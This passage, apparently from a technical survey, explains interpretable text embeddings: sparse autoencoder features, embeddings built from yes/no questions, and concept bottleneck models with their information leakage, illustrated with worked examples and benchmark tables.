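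The autoencoder also used two to eight times fewer tokens than the other two methods. Comparing three models with their competitors took it 3.5 million tokens, against 25.3 and 27.5 million for the others, which had to reread the answers for every comparison. Comparing only two models took it 0.7 million, against 1.7 and 1.3 million. The saving in money could differ, because 2.4 of the autoencoder's 3.5 million tokens went through the 70B reader, while the other methods mostly used the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

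The second task was to find properties that occur together unexpectedly. For features i and j, let p(i) and p(j) be the shares of texts in which each is active, and p(i, j) the share in which both are. The measure is

NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) ÷ (p(i) × p(j)) ] ÷ −log p(i, j)

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features are each active in 10 of 1,000 texts and share 8 of them, it is 0.91. Features with related labels, such as "dog" and "pet", would also score highly, so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

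In a test, ten artificial texts were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. Some were Croatian texts full of emojis, and others explained the rules of baseball in slang. The autoencoder recovered these combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

The most convincing case concerns the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many mathematical answers contained "I hope it is correct", a phrase the developers had requested when they generated the data. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. Problems with several parts and a character triggered it most, and it also appeared in answers to some programming problems.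 They had not found this correlation with the language model they used for comparison.

### Keeping only the relevant features

Jiang and colleagues call their embeddings "controllable" because a user can keep the features relevant to a question and ignore the rest. The user describes a property in words, and a dense embedding model finds the features whose labels are most similar to the description. Selecting features gives the user control over the analysis, but it does not change the reader or correct a wrong feature. The selection also depends on the labels, since a user cannot select a feature whose label fails to describe what it does.

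In the third task, clustering, two texts count as similar if they share many active features:

similarity = features active in both texts ÷ features active in at least one

Grouping 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by their dense embeddings produced groups about time, money and counting objects. Grouping them by only the 500 features closest to "step by step reasoning" produced groups that reflected how the solutions were written. Solutions in one group used "First" and "Then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third began with the calculations.

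These groups had less consistent boundaries than the dense embeddings' groups. Given only the group descriptions, a language model assigned 55 to 75 percent of each group's texts to their original group. For the dense embeddings, the figure ranged from 42 to 98 percent, with two of the three groups above 90. Selecting features also failed to separate tweets by sentiment or emotion, and dense embeddings did no better. An autoencoder may have many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, so it can separate two sad tweets more clearly than a sad tweet from a surprised one.

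The fourth task was retrieval by property, such as finding all answers in which a chatbot repeats itself. The benchmark had six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each, and a language model labeled the matching texts. The strongest competing method, "OpenAI + LLM" in the table, used a language model to write phrases that a matching text might contain, then searched for them with OpenAI's dense embeddings. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 when every matching text ranks above every other text.

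| Collection | OpenAI + LLM | Sparse autoencoder | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed texts) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The autoencoder was ahead on four of the six collections, though barely on biology. Combining the two rankings gave the best result on every collection except reasoning traces, which suggests the methods find different texts.

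For the query about repetition, dense embeddings returned texts that discussed repetition, while the autoencoder returned texts that were themselves repetitive, such as one with "de la peur et de la peur". The autoencoder scored 0.532 on that query, compared with 0.129 for OpenAI + LLM. On prompts that asked for a fictional story, however, the autoencoder scored only 0.110, compared with 0.719 for OpenAI + LLM.

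The results also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Versions trained on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B did worse at describing differences between collections. One of them, with about 16,000 features, found none of the hidden combinations. A readable embedding can only reveal patterns for which it has features, and none of this version's labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

### Autoencoders trained on finished embeddings

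Other researchers train the autoencoder on embeddings that already represent a whole text. This takes less compute than running a large reader model and needs no maximum over tokens, but the autoencoder cannot recover information that the embedding model lost when it compressed the text into one vector.

O'Neill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astronomy and 153,000 computer science abstracts. The features ranged from narrow scientific topics to humorous writing. In larger autoencoders, broad features often split into narrower ones, so what counts as a single concept depends partly on the autoencoder's size.

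Such features also let a user change a search without rewriting the query. O'Neill and colleagues set one active feature of a query to zero, raised another, decoded the result and searched with the new vector. A language model compared the old and new results and guessed from five options which features had changed. When the new query vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the originals, it guessed right about 20 percent more often than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. The test used only features whose labels had scored very well, so a typical feature may work less reliably.

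Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, measured how much search quality the translation costs. They trained an autoencoder on embeddings of 8.8 million passages and added a second training objective, which rewards it for preserving the match between queries and documents. Search quality was measured as the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document:

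| Vectors used for the search | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.361 | 0.370 |
| Reconstructed, 128 active features | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| Sparse code, 128 active features | 0.331 | 0.298 |
| Sparse code, 32 active features | 0.272 | 0.242 |

The autoencoder was trained on MS MARCO passages, whereas BEIR contains other kinds of searches. With 128 active features, searching directly on the readable code lost 8 percent of the original score on MS MARCO and 19 percent on BEIR. Using 32 active features made the code easier for a person to take in, but increased the losses to 25 percent on MS MARCO and 35 percent on BEIR. Without the second objective, the code with 128 active features scored only 0.276 on MS MARCO.

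A feature's label can be misleading. For a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, the fourth strongest feature was labeled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The feature apparently combined two meanings of "court", which sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate.

*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) points out that most of this work explains the embeddings themselves and pays less attention to why a search returned a particular document.

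### Comparisons with simpler methods

A user who already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples can instead train a probe on the original vectors. Some studies found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did better than such probes, but these comparisons can easily give the autoencoder an unfair advantage. For example, the classifier may use each feature's maximum over all tokens, while the probe uses only the last token's vector.

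*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) added a fairer baseline, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token's dense vector. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this reduced the apparent advantage of the sparse features. They add that the choice of baseline cannot explain every disagreement between studies, which also used different models, data and classifiers.

The same study found a feature that predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. Jiang and colleagues note that it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, so it might fail on texts with different formatting. A dense probe could rely on the same shortcut without anyone noticing. The readable feature may not classify better, but people can inspect it and may notice the problem.

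Simple methods can also be better than sparse autoencoders at changing a model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction computed from the model's own vectors scored 84.5, while the corresponding method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods changed different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the features.

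### Unstable features and unread remainders

Two autoencoders trained on the same vectors from different random starting weights may learn different features. The training loss rewards accurate and sparse codes, and different sets of directions can do about equally well. SPINE had this problem with word vectors. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which some features recurred in separately trained autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose matching features between runs and testing whether changing the matched features has the same effect, because a feature can recur and still have the wrong label.

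The number of active features also affects how well an autoencoder recovers the true features. The survey describes an experiment with artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of the 128 with 20 active features, but only 23.4 percent with 50. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so such a failure would be hard to detect there.

A feature can be zero in the code even when the text has the property it represents. One cause is what researchers call absorption, where a specialised feature takes over some of the cases a broader one should cover. For example, a feature for rude sommeliers might activate on a review while the feature for unfriendly staff stays at zero. A restaurant owner who counted only the unfriendly-staff feature would miss that complaint.

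The code also doesn't capture all of the vector. The difference between the original and its reconstruction, e = x − x̂, has no labels, although the model may use it. This matters when someone edits a feature. In the example with two complaints, e is about (0.125, 0.22). Setting "cold food" to zero and decoding gives (0.75, 0), which removes both the complaint and e, so any change in the model's output could come from either. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding e back, which gives (0.875, 0.22) and changes only the selected feature. An analysis that uses only the code, as in the four tasks above, omits whatever e contains.

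Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a feature can be useful for a task even if it does not explain how the original model works. For a known property, they advise starting with a well-tuned probe and the same number of labels. An autoencoder makes more sense when its vocabulary serves many questions or helps people discover something they did not know to look for. For example, a restaurant owner should try a probe first to count complaints about staff, but has more reason to use an autoencoder to find out what changed in the reviews after a new chef arrived. If the owner has a list of specific questions, a language model could also answer them for each review.

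## Text embeddings built from yes/no questions

A restaurant owner with a fixed list of yes/no questions can represent each review as a list of ones and zeros, with one digit per question. The questions serve as labels for the features, so researchers don't have to label them after training, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. Developers do need a model that answers the questions.

### Reading a similarity score

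For a text x and m questions, the embedding is

e(x) = (a_1(x), a_2(x), …, a_m(x)), where a_i(x) = 1 if f_i(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here f_i(x) is a model's estimate of the probability that the answer to question i is "yes", and τ is a threshold. Take the review "The waiter was cold but the soup was hot" and a second one, "The host ignored us, and dinner cost a fortune". With invented probabilities and τ = 0.5, the embeddings are:

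| Question | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about a restaurant? | 0.95 → 1 | 0.92 → 1 |
| Was a member of staff unfriendly? | 0.85 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 |
| Was the food hot? | 0.90 → 1 | 0.05 → 0 |
| Was the meal expensive? | 0.04 → 0 | 0.97 → 1 |
| Was the food cold? | 0.35 → 0 | 0.03 → 0 |

Because every entry is 0 or 1, the dot product of the two vectors is the number of questions with a "yes" for both reviews, which is 2. The squared length of each vector is its own number of "yes" answers, which is 3 in both cases. The cosine similarity is therefore

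shared "yes" answers ÷ √(first review's "yes" answers × second review's "yes" answers) = 2 ÷ √(3 × 3) = 0.67

A reader can see where this score comes from. Both reviews are about a restaurant with unfriendly staff, but only one mentions hot food, and only the other mentions a high price. Shared "no" answers add nothing to the dot product.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 changes the first review's answer to "Was the food cold?" from "no" to "yes". The similarity falls to 2 ÷ √(4 × 3) = 0.58, and the first review's answers now describe the food as both hot and cold.

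### Letting a language model write the questions

An earlier system, CHiLL, relied on medical experts to write questions about patients' notes. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-4 to write the questions for their method, QA-Emb. They built it for neuroscience, where researchers want to know which properties of language drive activity in which part of the brain.

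The brain data came from three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. GPT-4 proposed 674 questions, and two smaller language models answered each one about the ten words before a given moment in the story. A linear model predicted brain activity from the answers. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.116, which was 26 percent higher than for an established readable method with 985 word-based features and 5 percent higher than for BERT, but 7 percent lower than for the best Llama model.

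Most of the questions were unnecessary. For one participant, a model with only 29 questions reached a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 word-based features. The weights also agreed with earlier findings. Those for the question "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?" highlighted brain areas known to respond to places.

QA-Emb did less well at search. With 2,000 questions, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the relevant document) was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25, a decades-old word-matching formula. Combining the two gave 0.80.

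The method is also expensive because a language model has to answer every question about every text. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated that answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551 at the prices of the time, even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini and 20 questions per prompt.

### Questions that separate clusters

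Sun and colleagues also found that questions written in QA-Emb's way were often too general, with a "yes" for many texts. Their own method, CQG-MBQA, has four steps:

1. A dense embedding model, AnglE, converts 6.8 million texts into vectors, and an algorithm groups these into 5,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini sees 6 texts from the cluster, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere. It writes ten questions that should get a "yes" for the first 6 texts and a "no" for the other 36.
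3. A filter scores the questions, keeps up to four per cluster and removes near-duplicates, which leaves 9,614.
4. A small classifier for each question learns to predict GPT-4o-mini's answers.

The texts from neighbouring clusters make the questions more specific. For example, "Does it live in water?" separates whales and dolphins from giraffes but not from sharks, while "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates them from both giraffes and sharks.

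To score a question, GPT-4o-mini answers it for five new texts from the cluster, three from neighbouring clusters and two from elsewhere:

quality = (share of "yes" answers inside the cluster) − (share of "yes" answers outside it)

Suppose a cluster contains complaints about waiters, and its neighbours contain other restaurant reviews. "Was a member of staff unfriendly?" gets a "yes" for four of the five texts inside the cluster and one of the five outside, so its quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. "Is the text about a restaurant?" gets a "yes" for all five texts inside, but also for the three outside texts that come from neighbouring clusters, so its quality is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

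With five texts on each side, a single different answer changes the score by 0.2. The mix of texts also allows a question to score well even if almost any text would get a "yes". In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied CQG-MBQA to a hospital note about a patient with lung cancer, and one of the top three questions was "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?" Such a question can score 0.6 if the neighbouring clusters consist of diet advertisements, because only the two texts from elsewhere lower its score. Unrelated texts then share a "yes" and look more similar than they are.

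The fourth step makes the method affordable. GPT-4o-mini answers each question for only 1,000 texts, at a total cost of about $31. The classifiers learn from these answers and take AnglE's vector as their only input. Sun and colleagues put the cost of embedding all 8.8 million passages at $41, including the training data.

### From specific questions to general ones

To explain a similarity score in full, a person has to read every question answered "yes" for both texts. Sun and colleagues call the number of these questions the cognitive load. It is 2 for the two restaurant reviews, but averages 449 for pairs of texts in CQG-MBQA. At three seconds per question, reading 449 questions would take over 22 minutes.

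In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) try to shorten the list of questions. They divide the same collection into 40 clusters, then split each cluster into five and repeat the split twice, which gives four levels. GPT-4o-mini writes questions for the clusters at every level, so the questions become more specific further down. After filtering, the second level has 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914. Their baseline, a new version of CQG-MBQA with a single round of clustering, has 16,419.

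Each question also gets a more general "parent" question. GPT-4o-mini turns the questions into statements, and a natural language inference model estimates how likely each specific statement is to imply each candidate parent. The candidate most likely to be implied becomes the parent. When several shared questions have the same parent, the reader sees only the parent.

Oda and colleagues find a trade-off between cognitive load and performance. With a threshold of 0.3, going from the third level to the fourth adds many shared questions but improves performance only slightly, so they consider the third level the best balance. Raising the threshold reduces the load further, but performance declines above about 0.3. With equal numbers of questions from different levels, performance differed little at 0.3, but at 0.7 the general questions tended to do better because most of the specific ones got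 a "no" for nearly every text.

Replacing questions with their parents shortens the list without any loss in performance, but only because the similarity is still computed from the answers to the specific questions. The reader sees the parent instead, which can be wrong about the text. In one example, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" has the parent "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A history lesson would get a "yes" for the first question, but the reader would see the second. Between many pairs of levels, the inference model, which also chose the parents, judged that just over two thirds of specific questions implied their more general counterparts.

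### What the translation costs

CQG-MBQA and the hierarchical method both predict their answers from AnglE's vectors, so comparing them with AnglE shows how much performance is lost by converting the vectors to yes/no answers. The similarity column gives the correlation with human ratings, and the clustering column measures how well the groups match known categories. The retrieval column measures how close relevant documents are to the top of the first ten results. All scores are out of 100, and the threshold is 0.5.

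| Vectors | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.8 | 28.3 | 11.3 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| AnglE | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Word counts | 56.2 | 10.6 | 24.0 |
| Questions written as in QA-Emb | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| CQG-MBQA | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Oda and colleagues, level 2 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Oda and colleagues, level 3 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
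| Oda and colleagues, level 4 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |

CQG-MBQA scores about 10 percent lower than AnglE on similarity, 16 percent lower on clustering and 47 percent lower on retrieval. BM25 scored 43.2 on the same retrieval tasks, well above every set of questions. A search often depends on a name or number that none of the questions covers. The third level is also a less obvious choice for retrieval, where it scores 14 percent lower than the fourth.

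BERT is a weak baseline here because it had not been trained to produce vectors for whole texts. The comparison with QA-Emb is also somewhat unfair, because Benara and colleagues wrote their prompts for a particular task, while Sun and colleagues used a single general prompt and answered the questions with their own classifiers, which need little compute.

### A readable question with an unreliable answer

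The similarity score depends only on readable entries, as with a count of sparse autoencoder features. The weakest step is getting from the text to the yes/no answers.

Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers to imitate GPT-4o-mini. On texts held out from training, 96 percent of the classifiers' answers matched GPT-4o-mini's, but a classifier that always answered "no" would have matched 88 percent. Only 74 percent of the classifiers' "yes" answers matched, which is more important because only "yes" answers contribute to the similarity. About one in four of the reasons that a reader sees for a single text would therefore contradict GPT-4o-mini.

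One possible cause is that the classifiers recognise topics. Half of the training texts for each question come from the cluster that GPT-4o-mini wrote the question for, so a classifier for "Was a member of staff unfriendly?" could do fairly well by answering "yes" whenever a review discusses the staff. The label would be readable but would not describe what the classifier detects. Researchers could test this by changing "The waiter was cold" to "The waiter was kind" and checking whether the answer changes.

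In an example from Oda and colleagues, the model answers "yes" to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" for the search query "what level is blood pressure too low". Those seven words don't seem to justify that answer, but a classifier might give it if the query's vector is close to those of medical articles.

Language models also make mistakes when they read the text themselves. Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 sets of labelled texts, each with its own yes/no question. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on "Is the input about math research?" The models answered "yes" to most of the negative examples, which came from fields such as chemistry and contained numbers and formulas. Newer models would probably do better, but a classifier trained on a language model's labels still inherits that model's mistakes.

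Benara and colleagues also trained a model that needs less compute to answer the questions, and 88.5 percent of its answers matched those of the language model. The mismatches hardly affected the predictions of brain activity, because each prediction combines many answers and the errors partly cancel out. An error could still mislead a person who reads a single answer.

### Similarity in place of answers

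One version of QIME, Tang and colleagues' method for medical texts, selects questions by their similarity to the text instead of answering them. A language model first writes 8,855 questions with the help of a database of medical concepts. A dense model, MedEmbed, then turns the text and all the questions into vectors, and the 256 questions closest to the text get a 1. A variant also avoids choosing questions that are too similar to each other.

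A question can be close to a text even when its answer is "no". For example, the hospital note reports that a scan found no blocked coronary artery, but a question about blocked coronary arteries would probably still be close to the note. The top-ranked question that Tang and colleagues list for this note is "Is there a focus on pain control in terminally ill or cancer patients?" The note mentions chest pain and cancer, but not pain control.

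Yet this version did better on benchmarks than the one with trained classifiers. With the variant that avoids similar questions, average scores rose from 43.6 to 44.9 for clustering and from 32.2 to 41.1 for retrieval. MedEmbed itself scored 44.6 and 49.4. These tasks only require that similar texts get similar lists of questions, whether or not "yes" is the right answer, so a high benchmark score is not evidence that the answers are correct.

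Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, describe a text by its similarity to 500 other texts, called anchors, instead of by answers to questions. They choose anchors that are as far apart as possible to cover many subjects. Each dimension is the cosine similarity between the AnglE vectors of the text and one anchor. In an example with scientific paper titles, a title about recognising names in text scores 0.76 on an anchor about the same task and 0.36 on one about antennas.

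LDIR keeps more of AnglE's performance than the questions do, scoring 82.8 on similarity, 38.7 on clustering and 46.7 on retrieval. But its dimensions are harder to interpret, because a reader cannot tell from a similarity score what two texts have in common. For the hospital note, one of the three closest anchors was a horoscope for the star sign Cancer. A reader can guess that the word "cancer" caused the match, but cannot tell from the score of 0.497. Wang and colleagues rate their own vectors as medium in interpretability and yes/no questions as high.

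They also tried to show the reason by using separate encoders for grammar, meaning, sentiment and inference. This version averaged 61.4 on three similarity datasets, compared with 74.4 for CQG-MBQA.

### What cognitive load leaves out

Most of the evidence that these embeddings are readable comes from measurements of cognitive load. Wang and colleagues compared cognitive load across methods on the similarity tasks. To make LDIR's embeddings binary, they set the values for the 25 closest anchors to 1 and the rest to 0.

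| Vectors | Similarity score | Cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 56.2 | 6 |
| Questions written as in QA-Emb | 65.2 | 1,467 |
| CQG-MBQA, 9,614 questions | 77.6 | 449 |
| CQG-MBQA, 1,000 questions (estimate) | 75.2 | 43 |
| LDIR, 500 anchors as ones and zeros | 75.9 | 14 |

The estimate for 1,000 questions is that the reading load falls by about 90 percent and the similarity score by about 3 percent, which suggests that most of the reading is avoidable.

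Cognitive load is useful for comparing longer and shorter lists of the same kind, but much less useful for comparing different kinds of dimension, because it counts a word, a question and a whole anchor text equally. LDIR's load also cannot exceed 25, because only 25 anchors get a 1. Cognitive load doesn't measure whether the questions are understandable, so replacing every question with random letters would not change it.

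A low load can even be a sign of failure. For clusters, Oda and colleagues measure load by counting the questions answered "yes" for every text in the cluster. A cluster of unrelated texts may have no such questions, so it gets the best possible score despite having no clear topic.

The count and the cosine similarity also treat every shared question as equally important, so neither helps a person who has time for only five of the 449 questions choose which five to read. Sun and colleagues illustrate their method with nine selected questions about two studies of cocoa and chocolate, such as "Is the content related to personal health or well-being?" These are easy to read, but a user would be given all 449.

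Oda and colleagues inspected only a sample of their questions and write that a more comprehensive human evaluation is needed. Such a study could show people the shared questions for several pairs of texts and ask them to predict which pair the system rates as most similar. It could also ask people to answer the questions themselves, to measure how often they answer "yes" where the embedding records a "yes".

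## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts named concepts from the input and then uses those concepts to predict a label, such as a bird's species. The concepts can be answers to yes/no questions. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Its main attraction is that a person who doubts a prediction can look at the concepts behind it, correct a wrong one and get a new prediction. This works as intended only if each concept's value represents only the named concept, but in many CBMs the value also carries other information.

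### Two stages and three ways to train them

A CBM consists of two functions:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The first stage, g, turns an input x into a list of concept values c, usually probabilities between 0 and 1. The second stage, f, which can be a simple weighted sum, turns those values into a label y. Training requires examples that have both a label and concept annotations, and it can take three forms:

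- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and fits f to the labels, with the annotated concepts as its input. The two stages meet only after training.
- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to the concept values that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising (label error) + λ × (concept error), where a larger λ gives the concepts more weight.

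According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026), joint training gives the most accurate labels, independent training gives the most accurate concepts but less accurate labels, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose a restaurant chain uses a CBM to send each complaint either to the kitchen (a positive score) or to the floor manager (a negative score). The model reads "The waiter was cold but the soup was hot" and wrongly concludes that the food was cold. With invented numbers:

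| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly staff | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Cold food | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Undercooked food | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.9 | −1.5 |

The model sends a review to the kitchen. An employee sees "cold food: 0.8" and changes the value to 0, so the model sends the review to the floor manager instead. Changing a predicted concept value like this is called an intervention, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

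Some models use unbounded concept scores, so there is no obvious value for "present". *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in using the 95th percentile of a concept's predicted probabilities in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

Most intervention experiments involve no people. A program replaces predicted values with the dataset's annotations, one after another, and records how label accuracy changes. This measures what someone who always answered correctly could achieve.

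### What the bottleneck costs

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared CBMs with an unrestricted network on three image collections. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species, AwA2 has 50 kinds of animals, and aPY is a smaller benchmark of objects. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
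| CBM, joint training | 70.8 | 87.6 | 79.7 |
| CBM, independent training | 63.9 | 85.2 | 79.2 |

The loss ranges from about 2 to 28 points. On CUB, concept accuracy was 95.6 percent with both kinds of training, but label accuracy differed by 7 points. Galliamov and colleagues also tried penalizing the amount of information the concepts keep about the image. The penalty raised the jointly trained CBM to 86.0 percent on aPY but only to 72.7 percent on CUB.

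A bottleneck can also help when a task consists of separate conditions. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to check Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit exactly once. Models could leave difficult boards to a person, but had to be right on 99 percent of the boards they decided. The CBM decided 80 percent of the boards, while an unrestricted network decided 3 percent. However, the CBM learned from 27 annotations per board in addition to the label, which gave it an advantage in training.

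### Concepts supplied by language models

Annotating 27 or 112 concepts for every example is expensive, so developers increasingly use other models to do it. Moreau and colleagues built a CBM that classifies news articles that include photographs. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate the list of concepts. CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space, scored each concept by its cosine similarity to the photograph, and a text embedding model did the same for the article's abstract. The researchers used the sum of the two scores as the annotation. The CBM classified 98.1 percent of articles correctly, compared with 98.5 percent for a similar model without a bottleneck.

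However, similarity may be a poor substitute for annotation. As with the medical questions in QIME, a text can score as similar to a concept that it mentions only to rule it out. A CBM trained on such scores can reproduce them almost perfectly and still be wrong about which concepts apply to the text.

To study such errors, Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of fictional robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". A known rule links a robot's body parts to its type, so the researchers always know the right answer. They trained CBMs on several sets of concepts, then replaced the values of uncertain concepts with the true ones. An unrestricted network was right 88 percent of the time.

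| Concepts | No corrections | Up to one per robot | Up to three | All uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The same list, annotated by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |

When the CBM had the concepts used in the true rule, correcting their values made it more accurate than the unrestricted network. The second row shows the effect of a missing concept. The sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, so an annotator who listed those six would have no concept for the other four. In the test, 40 percent of the robots had one of those four shapes. Even when every concept had the right value, the CBM was right on only 77 percent of these robots, compared with 92 percent of the rest.

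In the last two rows, correct answers unexpectedly made the models less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore rounded each of the model's own concept values to 0 or 1. This changed none of its answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the second stage had relied on information in the unrounded values. Some of the drop may also have occurred simply because rounding gave the second stage more extreme numbers than it was trained on.

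Language models can also make the corrections, but their average accuracy may not show how much those corrections help. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80 percent of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42 percent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model's achieved only 11 percent. The expert's errors were spread evenly across concepts, but the language model made most of its errors on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

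### How 0.51 and 0.53 can give away the label

Leakage, the information that a concept's name does not cover, can hide in tiny differences between predicted values. In an invented example, species A and species B both have hooked beaks, and "hooked beak" is the only concept. The first stage gives it a value of 0.51 for every bird of species A and 0.53 for every bird of species B. The second stage computes

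score = 1000 × (hooked beak) − 520

and predicts B if the score is positive. Species A gets −10 and species B gets 10, so every label is right. The concept is also right for every bird, because both values round to "present".

Joint training rewards this solution. Concept error is commonly measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It is 0.67 at a probability of 0.51 and 0.63 at 0.53, so the difference between the species hardly affects it. The label error, measured the same way, falls from 0.69 for a coin flip to almost zero. The same encoding works with 0.97 and 0.99, where the model also appears confident about the beak.

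In sequential training, the label error doesn't affect the first stage. But the first stage may still give slightly different values to two species that look different, and the second stage can learn to use the difference. In independent training, the second stage can't do this because it receives the value 1 for both species.

The explanation for both birds is "hooked beak: present". A reader would reasonably conclude that the beak does not distinguish the two species, although the model uses only the beak to distinguish them.

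Interventions fail too. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at a bird of species A, sees that its beak is hooked, and confirms the concept by setting it to 1. The score becomes 480, so the label changes from A to B. If the birdwatcher had wrongly entered 0, the score would have been −520 and the label would have remained correct.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial datasets whose concepts contained no information about the label. CBMs that passed unrounded concept values to the label predictor still predicted the label with high accuracy. Rounding the values reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, as expected with uninformative concepts.

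*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warned that rounding concept predictions to yes or no does not fully prevent leakage. Eight yes/no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code. A model with 112 concepts could therefore encode the species in a pattern of a few wrong answers and still have high concept accuracy.

### What the measures detect

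Concept accuracy is the percentage of rounded values that match the annotations, so it cannot detect information in the decimals. It is 100 percent in the beak example. Measuring leakage requires a way to quantify information. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y in bits, and is 1 bit for two equally common species. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

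*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as what the predicted concepts ĉ reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Knowing that the beak is hooked leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. Also knowing the predicted value removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula to measure how much information the unrounded values add to hard values, which are all 0 or 1.

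*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates two kinds of leakage. Moreau and colleagues give the formulas as

concept-task leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] ÷ H(y))

inter-concept leakage of i and j = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] ÷ √(H(ĉ_i) × H(ĉ_j)))

The concept-task leakage score measures extra information about the label, and it reaches its maximum of 1 in the beak example. The inter-concept leakage score measures extra information that two concepts share. It is above zero if, for example, black wings and hooked beaks occur independently but the value for "hooked beak" rises whenever the wings are black.

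The first formula has a blind spot. By the rules of mutual information,

I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) = I(ĉ_i; y | c_i) − I(c_i; y | ĉ_i)

The right side is the leaked information minus the information the prediction has lost, so a poor concept detector that loses as much as it leaks scores zero. The formula covers one concept at a time, so it can miss leaked information that is encoded across several concepts. All these quantities must be estimated from limited data, which is difficult for continuous values.

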